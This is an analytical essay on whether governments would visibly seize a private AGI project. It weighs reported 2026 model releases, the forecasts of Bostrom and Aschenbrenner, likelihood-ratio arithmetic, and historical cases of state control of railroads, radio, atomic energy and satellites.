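# Government takeover of a private AGI project, and the signs of a secret one

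## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all openly aim to build it (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and in September 2026 OpenAI's president said he believed his company had achieved it. Many people doubt this, and one of their arguments is that if a company had AGI, the government would already know and would have seized it. Since no government has seized OpenAI, they conclude that it doesn't have AGI. The usual reply is that a company or a classified programme (government work that only people with clearance and a need to know may lawfully know about) could have AGI without the public knowing.

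Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* lists the leading American ones as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which have Chinese rivals. Private money funds the American work, and some of it now comes through the stock market. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an opinion article and a weak source for anything else, reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. A government that wanted such a system would therefore ordinarily have to take it from its owners.

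### The steps inside each claim

The claim about seizure has several parts. Officials have to find out about the system, recognise that it is AGI, want it and take it, all in a way the public would notice. Someone can accept most of these steps and still reject the conclusion.

The most confident version of the claim is in an online forum post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human level). The writer agrees that nationalisation is unlikely but thinks the government wouldn't need it. In the writer's view, a couple of armed officials could walk into the company and say that the government wants a part in every consequential decision, and if the law stood in the way, Congress would quickly change it. That may be right, but if a takeover can happen this way, not having seen one is only weak evidence that none has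 happened.

A commenter in another forum discussion, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, starts from nearly the same premise, that a government that took the companies at their word would nationalise the work or ban it. The American government was doing neither, so the commenter infers that officials are clueless, whereas the doubter infers that no AGI exists. The commenter separately doubts that the companies' statements are accurate. A reply in the same discussion offers a third explanation, that governments often turn their attention to a problem, miss what matters about it, and leave the mistake in place for decades. Forum comments aren't evidence of how governments behave, but these show that the absence of a takeover is consistent with at least three explanations.

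The reply about secrecy is weak for a different reason, because it establishes only that a company could hide an AGI, which is no reason to think that one is doing so. To give a reason, somebody has to produce a sign of a hidden project, or at least show that such a project would leave no sign.

### What would the government be seizing?

The best test of whether anyone would recognise AGI on sight came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". The launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills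 improve*. OpenAI did claim, in *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" a test called ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, meaning that the test has no room left to measure improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal, and then win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one for each harness it used (a harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back). Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. Under the Provider Adapter harness, Astra's internal reasoning also carried over from one request to the next, with long histories condensed, and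 it scored 99.9%. In the adapter runs at the highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

ARC Prize called this a step change but declined to call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, which the real world mostly lacks, and the foundation had warned when it launched the test that a saturated score would not prove AGI. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short. Critics questioned a change in the headline score, which was 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI may simply have swapped in the better run, since the foundation's own results list 98.6% for Astra's highest effort setting and 99.9% for a lower one.

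The dispute over scores reflects a deeper one over what to measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people do. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, just as a clerk can do every job in the office well but be slow to learn a new one. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning and provides little evidence about work, which is why EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) concluded in late October that the scores leave open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks, but it did report 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on multi-step business workflows. Those figures look low for a claim that AGI has arrived,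 if AGI means doing "nearly all cognitive work", though OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other models and not with people. In the same tables, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra, 65.7 to 61.2, on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If Astra is AGI, then by that index Fable 5.1 was too, and a government seeking to take over AGI would have had to seize two companies.

Experts and executives disagree about whether OpenAI's Astra is AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained Astra, announced three days after the launch that AGI had arrived. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence, and estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the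 policy researcher Miles Brundage. On launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had granted that the model looked like a real advance and predicted trouble with open-ended tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" just days before, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

This vagueness matters because a government needs an occasion to seize a project. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had terms that depended on AGI being reached, so somebody would have had to say when that happened. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman telling reporters that AGI no longer triggers anything and is a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The US government did not create an occasion either. Brockman says it looked at Astra before the release and asked for no changes. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls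 out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, this review is voluntary and expressly not a system of prior approval, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

Officials examined a system that Brockman, its maker's president, calls AGI, and it then went on sale. Perhaps they did not think it was AGI, or perhaps they agreed with Brockman but did not think they had the right to take it. A government cannot seize AGI as soon as it appears if experts disagree about which systems qualify. The experts were no closer to agreement by November, when Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence was arriving. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that nobody had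 yet verified the proof.

### Hidden from whom?

A hidden capability is something an AI system can do that its holder has not disclosed to particular outsiders. An outsider is anyone without access to the project: the public, rival companies, foreign states and sometimes the developer's own government. A system can be unreleased without its capabilities being hidden. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and the public knows of such results even though it cannot use the models.

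"Without our knowing" therefore covers four quite different situations.

A company might hide a capability from its own government. Of the four possibilities, this is the only one that directly contradicts the claim about seizure. In December 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi passed on, in *Being Against Handoverism*, a call from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, for the government to quickly get much better visibility into the companies through reports on how far they have automated their own research. This is evidence of a gap in what officials know, but not that anyone is using the gap to hide an AGI.

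A company and its government might together hide the capability from the public. Officials would then know everything, and might already have the say in consequential decisions described in the forum post. Because the arrangement would be secret, the lack of an announced takeover is almost no evidence about whether it exists.

The government might have built the system itself, as it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, in which case there would be no company to seize. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default, describe a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures. They say it could replace the current race between private companies, but they do not suggest that one is running in secret.

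The project might also belong to a foreign state. The US government can spy on a Chinese laboratory or sabotage it, but cannot nationalise it. Barnett and Scher think that states can probably see much of each other's work for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Intelligence agencies do not usually publish what they see.

Evidence against one of these may not affect the others. Suppose honest government inspectors searched every server at OpenAI and found nothing beyond what the company had disclosed. That would nearly rule out that OpenAI was deceiving its government, but a programme in a military laboratory, or one in China, would be just as likely as before. If the inspectors were in on a joint secret, the public could learn nothing from their clean report. Anyone who argues that "they could never hide it" has to specify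 who is hiding it, and from whom.

### How much government makes a takeover?

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, with or without compensation. Control without ownership means the state decides what a private company may build, release or sell. People who say "the government would have seized it" usually picture nationalisation, but a government can exert a lot of control over a company before it takes ownership.

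Testing agreements are at the mild end of government involvement. According to Townhall, the leading developers signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 under which each would let third-party evaluators work inside its laboratories. Such an agreement gives a government knowledge, but it gives control only if somebody can stop a release because of what the evaluators find. Binding orders, such as Washington's 2026 orders against Anthropic, go further because the company must do what the state requires and stop what it forbids. Under a compulsory contract, the company must also supply the state with a system on terms it would have refused in a free negotiation. An equity stake makes the state a part-owner. Its influence then depends on the votes or vetoes that come with the shares, so a small stake with a veto over sales may matter more than a large stake without one.

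Full government ownership is at the far end, and people were still arguing about it in 2026. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) urged the United States in November to nationalise the AI companies and proposed giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". Adam Thierer had taken the opposite side in June in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every revolution in information technology brings calls for central management or even state ownership.

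The doubter's argument depends on which point on this range is meant. It is easy to check that no government has nationalised a frontier developer, but much harder to check that none controls one, because orders and contracts can be secret and even a published agreement may be stricter in practice than on paper. It is a mistake to treat proof of the first claim as proof of the second.

### What an observation is worth

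The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose you ring a friend's doorbell and nobody answers. The claim is that she is out. If she is out, silence is certain. If she is at home, say she misses the bell one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, which is 10. To use it, multiply it by the odds you gave the claim beforehand:

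odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If you started with even odds that she was out, the odds that she is out are now 10 to 1, or about 91%. Now suppose that she wears headphones all day and misses the bell eight times in ten. The same silence then has a ratio of 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, and raises the chance that she is out only from 50% to about 56%. An observation with a ratio of exactly 1 is not evidence either way, even if it seems striking.

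A second silence is further evidence only if it adds information that the first did not. If someone has not responded to you and then does not answer the phone either, headphones would explain both silences, and in that case the unanswered call adds little. Similarly, the absence of a press leak, of a whistleblower and of an announcement are not three separate proofs if a single secrecy order would account for all of them.

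The argument from government inaction is that no company has AGI, because no government has visibly taken over an AGI project. If no company had AGI, we would expect to see no takeover. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often a government with an AGI inside its borders would also show no visible sign of a takeover.

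## Does the lack of a government takeover show that no AGI exists?

Before anyone can see a government take over a company's AGI, five things have to happen:

1. The state detects the project.
2. It recognises that the project has AGI, or nearly has it.
3. It wants control.
4. It chooses a takeover as the way to get control.
5. The public can see the takeover.

The doubter's argument works only if all five steps are very likely. The five together can't be more probable than the least likely one, so a single doubtful step makes the lack of a takeover weak evidence that no AGI exists, however sure the other four are. The argument also applies only to a private company on the state's own territory.

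### Two forecasts of a takeover

The best-known version of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that once respected scientists commonly believed superintelligence might be near, the major intelligence agencies would probably start watching the people working on it. A project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". He also thought governments would likely try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to takeoff, the point at which an AI's abilities start to climb rapidly past the human level. *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the first passage as an example of political naivety, mainly because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security state.

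Bostrom was more careful than the people who now repeat the idea that a government would take over an AGI project. In his account, governments act only if they believe a project is close to succeeding, and he says in the same chapter that intelligence agencies could fail completely to notice one.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027/28 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. Later in the chapter, he writes that it will be under way by "late 26/27/28". He expects AI to advance in leaps until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is imminent. Along the way, he expects a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the American companies. In his scenario,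 the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027. The companies then "voluntarily" merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.

He models the change of mood on early 2020. In late February American officials were still playing down covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. This is a fair example of how quickly a frightened government can move. But officials in 2020 could count covid cases and deaths, and there is no comparable count for AGI.

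At the end of 2026 it is too early to judge the forecast, because the period it covers has only just begun. Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and the unreleased models' results in mathematics fit that expectation. The White House accord of September also somewhat resembles the "voluntary" arrangement he described. But there is no sign yet of the merger he predicted. OpenAI put Astra on general sale, and Anthropic reportedly went to the stock market on its own. For Aschenbrenner to be right, companies that still compete for customers and investors would have to join a single national effort within about two years.

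Aschenbrenner is sure that the government would step in if a company built superintelligence, but he leaves open when. He allows that officials may not understand what is happening until AI systems are already rapidly improving themselves. On his account, an AGI could therefore exist for some time before the government took it over, so the lack of a takeover is only weak evidence that no AGI exists.

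### Would officials notice it and understand it?

Detecting the project is the easier part. Training frontier systems takes so many chips that Bostrom's 2014 worry no longer applies to them. He worried that AI research needed only a personal computer and that an ordinary software business could serve as a front. He also pointed out that a state that cares only about the leading project has to watch only the few projects with the most resources, which in 2026 belong to a few famous companies. Officials could visit each company and ask to be kept informed, and the laws on exporting military technology would make it unwise to refuse.

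A government may know that a project exists without knowing what its newest model can do, and recognizing that the model is AGI is harder still. Levin and Maas (2020) argue that research may reach a point where the route to AGI is clear enough for a Manhattan-style effort to shorten it greatly. If states perceive that research has reached this point, their incentives could shift rather suddenly. But whether it has may stay unclear to them for as long as experts disagree, as they did over Astra.

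The US government was slow to pursue even the atomic bomb, the usual example of a state seizing its chance. *Situational Awareness* recounts that Albert Einstein's 1939 letter led President Roosevelt's government to set up a uranium committee, which achieved little at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of support. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, about two years after Einstein's letter. According to Bostrom, Roosevelt remained sceptical even when the project was at full scale.

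Officials may also avoid AI because they associate it with hype, as Bostrom foresaw. But people in national security think about the balance of power for a living, and they will probably take AGI seriously before elected politicians do. They will also have had years of steadily improving models to learn from. These are good reasons to expect a government to recognise AGI eventually, but they don't show that it would do so in the first few months.

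### Would they take it over?

A government that recognised AGI would almost certainly want some control over it, partly for fear of theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aschenbrenner also argues, convincingly, that no government would leave a decisive military technology under the sole command of a chief executive.

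The government would not necessarily take over the company. Armies can't fight without electricity, yet the United States never launched a Manhattan Project for it. The government buys electricity like any other customer, just as it buys steel and computers. It can do so because it has an easier way to keep its secrets, which is to guard the last few steps of weapons production and leave most of the supply chain open. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and a great deal of electricity, but a rival with plenty of both still can't build one without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the government oversees far more of their production than it does for other weapons. If AGI is like electricity, and becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data and military tools, the government can guard those and buy the AGI from private companies.

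AGI may have no secret last step. A few engineers need only months to write the software that turns a model into a working agent. Nearly all the difficulty lies in training the model, which produces a file that a thief can copy. In that respect the weights are more like enriched uranium than electricity, because whoever has them has little work left to do. This seems to give the state a strong reason to guard the weights and vet the staff, but not to take over the company, because it can do both without owning it.

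The American government already exerts control over arms makers, usually without owning them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that it usually owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Boeing, but is their main customer, issues the security clearances and places its own employees in their plants. Aschenbrenner names these two companies as a model for what he expects, and says that his Project need not involve literal nationalisation. *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how Washington might control AI companies, argues that ownership would bring legal and political problems and might add little to the control the government wants.

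Private funding is another reason for a government to leave the companies alone. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, or roughly $100 billion a year at today's scale. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a plan for AI data centres centred on Texas, at about the same level. A government has less need to pay for a project that investors are already funding on that scale, so Stargate could be a reason not to have a Manhattan Project for AGI, although the article presents it as a step towards one.

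Seizing one company might also achieve little. If a competitor is a few months behind, the state would soon have to seize that company too, and then deal with the foreign laboratories further behind.

Bostrom's 2025 paper makes the best arguments the other way. Arms makers protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would be a more tempting target, because it would employ few people relative to its value, might be blamed for mass unemployment, and could be making enormous profits. By then Bostrom was arguing against nationalisation, but he evidently still thought seizure was a real risk, since he suggested ways to deter it. These included selling shares to foreign governments and political elites, putting data centres abroad, and giving a group of countries the power to switch off the company's American data centres. Such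 measures would give a government more to lose from seizure, and so make it less likely.

### Would anyone see it?

If the government bought or confiscated a famous company, it would have great difficulty concealing the takeover, because shareholders would want compensation and some of the staff would resign and talk. The takeover Aschenbrenner describes would be almost as conspicuous, because rival companies would merge and Congress would approve trillions of dollars in spending.

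The Manhattan Project is the standard counterexample to the claim that a government takeover would become public. It is weak evidence that a government could secretly absorb OpenAI, because it was a new wartime programme without customers or a share price. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that it existed, according to Bostrom, and Harry Truman, the vice president, did not know until Roosevelt died. Aschenbrenner thinks the country should not repeat this secrecy, and he wants the Senate to confirm the senior officials of a government AGI project.

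Control by contract is much easier to hide. If the government's relationship with an AI company looked like its relationship with Boeing, outsiders would see a defence contract, which is ordinary for a technology company. They could not tell whether officials were buying a service or making the decisions.

### A forecast that may help itself along

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, but he spends much of the chapter arguing that the Project is the only sane option. The New Atlantis notes that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. The objection is that describing AGI as a race for national survival makes the takeover he predicts more likely.

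The objection draws on securitisation theory, a theory in international relations. It holds that a problem becomes a security issue when someone in a position of authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees, which makes normally unthinkable measures acceptable. The number of deaths does not decide whether this happens. A country might well bomb a neighbour's missile site after a strike that killed five people, but it would be unlikely to bomb a neighbour's power station because its smoke killed ten people a year across the border. Aschenbrenner presents China as the threat and the United States as the thing to protect, and officials who accept this picture are more likely to use emergency powers, regardless of what AI systems can do at the time.

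There is some evidence that the essay had an effect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits it with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in its 2024 report. But *America's Superintelligence Project* also says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, so the commission could have got it elsewhere. The recommendation also hadn't produced much by mid-2025, when Bostrom wrote that no national government was publicly known to be running a frontier project.

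If the objection is right, a government might take over an AI company out of fear, before anyone had built an AGI. A takeover would then be poor evidence that AGI existed, and the lack of one would be slightly weaker evidence that it didn't.

### The argument in numbers

Putting numbers on the links shows which matters most. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. "Choice of takeover" combines the third and fourth links. It is the probability that a state that has recognised an AGI both wants control and takes over the project to get it. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

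chance of a visible takeover, if AGI exists = detection × recognition × choice of takeover × visibility

A confident doubter might choose 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.73. If a company had AGI, the chance of seeing no takeover would then be 0.27. If we assume for now that there would certainly be no takeover without AGI, the likelihood ratio in favour of "no AGI" is 1 divided by 0.27, or about 3.7, and the odds that AGI exists fall by that factor. Someone who had put the probability that AGI exists at 50% would now put it at about 21%, which is a substantial drop but well short of proof that there is no AGI.

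With 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, the product is only 0.13. The odds fall by a factor of about 1.2, and the same person's estimate drops from 50% to 46%.

The table starts from the confident figures and lowers them one at a time.

| Figures used | Chance of a visible takeover if AGI exists | Factor by which the odds of AGI fall |
|---|---|---|
| All four high | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| Visibility lowered to 0.8 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
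| Detection lowered to 0.8 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Recognition lowered to 0.7 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Choice of takeover lowered to 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| All four low | 0.13 | 1.2 |

Lowering only the probability that the government chooses a takeover weakens the argument nearly as much as lowering all the probabilities together. This is partly because that probability drops the most, but the low estimate is not extreme. If a government was 90% likely to want control, and took over the company in one out of three cases where it did, the probability would be 0.3. One in three may even be too high, given how much control Washington has over arms makers it doesn't own. At 0.3, the lack of a visible takeover would cut the odds that AGI exists by a factor of only 1.4, even if detection, recognition and visibility were perfect.

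The doubter might answer that "takeover" should include quiet control through contracts and informal pressure. That would raise the choice figure back to 0.9, but outsiders would notice such control much less often. If they noticed it three times in ten, the chance of a visible takeover would again be 0.24. A broader definition makes a takeover more likely but harder to see, and the two effects can cancel out.

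Two of the simplifications also make the argument look stronger than it is. The 0.73 is the chance that a visible takeover ever happens. If only a quarter of such takeovers would happen within a few months of the AGI's arrival, then a few months without one would cut the odds that an AGI exists by a factor of about 1.2, even on the confident figures. And if there were a 20% chance that officials would take over a project out of fear when no AGI existed, the factor of 3.7 would drop to about 3.

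The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a government would choose a takeover. To make it strong, the doubter has to show that governments usually take over a decisive technology openly, even when orders and contracts would give them most of what they want. The Manhattan Project isn't evidence of this, because the American government started the project itself and had no company to take the bomb from.

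## When have governments taken over private technology before?

The American government has several times taken control of private technology that already worked. The clearest cases come from the First World War, when it acted openly and under wartime laws. It mostly let the owners keep their property and gave up control soon after the war.

### Railroads, telephones and radio

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, freight bound for Europe jammed the East Coast ports. The railroads set up a voluntary board to coordinate their traffic, and for some months this helped. But by early November more than 180,000 loaded cars were stuck at the ports again, according to Financial History (2024). The federal railroad regulator told Congress that voluntary measures would never be enough. It proposed either suspending most antitrust law, so that the companies could operate as one, or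 taking possession of the whole system. President Woodrow Wilson took possession the day after Christmas, under a law that Congress had passed in 1916. (When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a law, the Supreme Court stopped him.)

The Federal Control Act (US Congress, 1918) set the terms for government control of the railroads. Each railroad could receive up to its average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the government kept anything the railroad earned above that. A company that disputed the amount could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. Railroads needed the president's approval to raise their dividends. The government had to return the track and trains within 21 months of a peace treaty, in about the same condition as it had found them.

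The government ran the trains through the railroads' own managers, whom it told to stop serving their individual companies' interests. It paid the owners just over $1 billion in all. Government control ended on 1 March 1920, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*. The railroads stayed in private ownership throughout, according to EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act*.

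The US government then took over the telephone and telegraph lines in the summer of 1918, when a telegraph strike was threatening. The Post Office ran the lines and paid the companies to use them. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) records that Wilson approved a law in July 1919 ordering the lines returned to the companies, and government control ended after one year.

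The Navy wanted to control radio permanently. It was by far the largest customer for ship radio, according to FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*. In December 1916, before the country was at war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. Once the war began, he got most of what he wanted without a vote. The Navy took over the radio stations on 7 April 1917, the day after the declaration of war, and private citizens could no longer legally have even a working receiver, according to United States Early Radio History. The Navy then bought most of the coastal stations of the two main companies, Federal Telegraph and the British-controlled American Marconi. The New York Herald (1918) reported that the purchases raised the Navy's total from 58 stations to 111.

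After the armistice, Daniels asked Congress to make the monopoly permanent. A congressman accused him of having taken over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress", and in January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill, so Daniels couldn't keep the technology he already possessed. Howeth attributes the defeat to the radio companies' lobbying and the Republican victory in the 1918 elections.

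### The founding of RCA

The Navy did better with persuasion. General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, the best transmitter of its day for sending radio signals across an ocean. The British Marconi company offered just over $3 million for 24 of them and wanted exclusive use. In April 1919 two naval officers, Rear Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper, asked General Electric's directors not to sell. They appealed to the directors' patriotism, and Bullard said the president wanted an American-controlled radio company. The directors broke off the sale, although the company had spent over $1 million on the machine and now had no one to sell it to.

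The solution was for General Electric (GE) to set up its own radio company. GE bought the British stake in American Marconi, which the British owners sold partly because they thought Congress might legislate against foreign-controlled stations. The new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), was formed in October 1919. Its articles barred foreigners from serving as directors and from voting more than 20% of the stock, and a naval officer soon began attending its board meetings.

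The government brought long-distance radio under an American company's control without seizing anything or passing a law. Daniels had declined to sign a draft agreement promising Navy support for a monopoly, but General Electric went ahead anyway. The public could see a new company with an admiral at its meetings, but not that the president had reportedly asked for it. Howeth found no record of the instructions that Daniels gave Bullard, and says that Wilson's part escaped scrutiny until 1929, after both Wilson and Bullard had died.

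The RCA case also counts against one of Bostrom's ideas for deterring seizure, selling shares in an AGI company to foreign governments. The Navy wanted American Marconi out of the business mainly because it was foreign-owned.

### Atomic energy

The Manhattan Project had no existing company to take over. The Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and the government owned the main plants and hired companies and universities to operate them. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. The project cost nearly $2 billion.

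The legal monopoly came after the war. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Congress also cancelled private patents on producing the material or using it in weapons, and promised the holders compensation. This is the nearest the United States has come to nationalising an entire technology, and it was relatively easy because the government already owned almost everything that mattered.

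The government loosened its monopoly once it seemed possible to sell electricity from reactors. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, although they couldn't own the fuel until 1964. Weapons remained a state monopoly. AI has developed in the opposite order, with a large private industry in place before any state project, so a law like the 1946 one would now take property from many investors.

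### Satellites, and two British purchases

In July 1962, AT&T's Telstar satellite relayed television across the Atlantic. Several senators wanted public ownership of communications satellites. The government had ample leverage, because AT&T depended on it for launches, but Congress chose a private company, COMSAT. It reserved half the shares for telecommunications companies, offered the other half to the public, and let the president appoint three of the fifteen directors. *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (1977) lists this debate and the wartime radio takeover among the few points at which American communications might have become a government service.

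Britain has been more willing to buy private companies. In 1868, after complaints about high prices and patchy service, Parliament authorised the Post Office to buy the country's private telegraph companies. The Post Office took over in 1870 and kept the telegraph for more than a century. The companies were profitable and the country was not fighting a major war, so this is the best historical case for the doubter. But the owners did very well, since the main companies received twenty times their yearly net profit.

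The British government took over Rolls-Royce to rescue it. The company had agreed to supply engines for a Lockheed airliner, and the cost of developing them bankrupted it in February 1971. The Conservative government had promised not to prop up failing firms, but it bought the company's aero-engine business from the receiver because the air force and several airlines depended on its engines. A later Conservative government sold the business to the public in 1987.

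### Strategic technologies that stayed private

Most American electricity stayed with private companies. Britain nationalised its electricity supply in 1948, but by then the industry was more than sixty years old.

The American aircraft industry is evidence against expecting a takeover, because companies such as Boeing and Lockheed remained private through the Second World War. The government bought nearly all the industry's aircraft and paid for most of its new factories, and it had the money, motive and emergency powers to take the companies as well. It occasionally intervened. In June 1941, soldiers occupied North American Aviation's plant in California to end a strike, but they left within a month.

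In 1962, during the Cold War, the US government bought practically every integrated circuit that American companies made, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. It didn't buy the companies, and within a decade they made most of their sales to commercial customers. The Army also paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, and the Air Force paid IBM to build the computers for its air-defence network. IBM went on to sell computers to businesses all over the world.

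In all of these industries the government could get what it needed by paying for it. The telegraph and the railroads were different because the complaint was about how the owners ran the whole network, and a government can't fix that by buying more. Buying more AI would likewise not help if officials thought that the AI companies were racing each other into danger.

### Can history supply a probability?

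A researcher on the Pivotal Research Fellowship has tried to use this history to estimate a base rate for how often the US government controlled important innovations. In the study, the government counts as having control if, just before the technology first succeeded, it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Ordinary regulation doesn't count, but a joint project with a company can.

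Bill Anderson-Samways compiled the list of cases, which runs from the automobile in 1886 to 2023. He included technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious goals that a serious scientific field pursued and achieved, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Some cases are counted as fractions because several teams shared the work, and the electronic computer scores 0.33 for government control. In total, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28%.

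| Group of innovations | Number controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 5.37 of 15.5 | 35% |
| Other years | 2.33 of 12 | 19% |
| Cost equivalent to over $1 billion today | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

The researcher describes these as exploratory guesses from a small sample. If just one of the three expensive government projects had gone the other way, the share would fall from 38% to 25%, and the gap between expensive and cheap projects would nearly disappear. The war years also form nearly one continuous block, from 1914 to the end of the Cold War, so anything else unusual about that period could explain the difference.

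Deciding when an invention happened is a worse problem. The study counts the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers were, regardless of what the government did with Boeing forty years later. Critics of the study point out that AI would count as private too under that rule, since the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement. The researcher replies that nobody knows which step towards AGI will prove crucial. That is true, but the 28% therefore mixes early inventions with large-scale deployments, and only the latter look much like AI in 2026.

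The list also includes foreign inventions. The automobile, for example, lowers the figure even though it came from Germany and so isn't evidence of what Washington does with American technology. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report from the think tank IAPS, excludes foreign inventions and sorts 35 American ones into overlapping classes. By its count, the government led 40% of the technologies with economy-wide uses, 57% of those with military and civilian uses, 63% of the ambitious scientific projects and 78% of the megaprojects, but only 23% of past AI developments. The relevant figure therefore depends mostly on which class AGI most resembles. Past AI developments seem the closest match, because they involve the same industry and some of the same companies, though none had anything like AGI's military importance.

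These percentages all show who led the development of each technology, but the doubter needs to know how often governments take technology from private owners. None of the 35 cases in the IAPS data was a nationalisation, in which a project starts in a private laboratory and the government moves it to a government laboratory before it is finished. The government had led many of the projects from the start and had nothing to seize, so there were fewer than 35 chances for a nationalisation.

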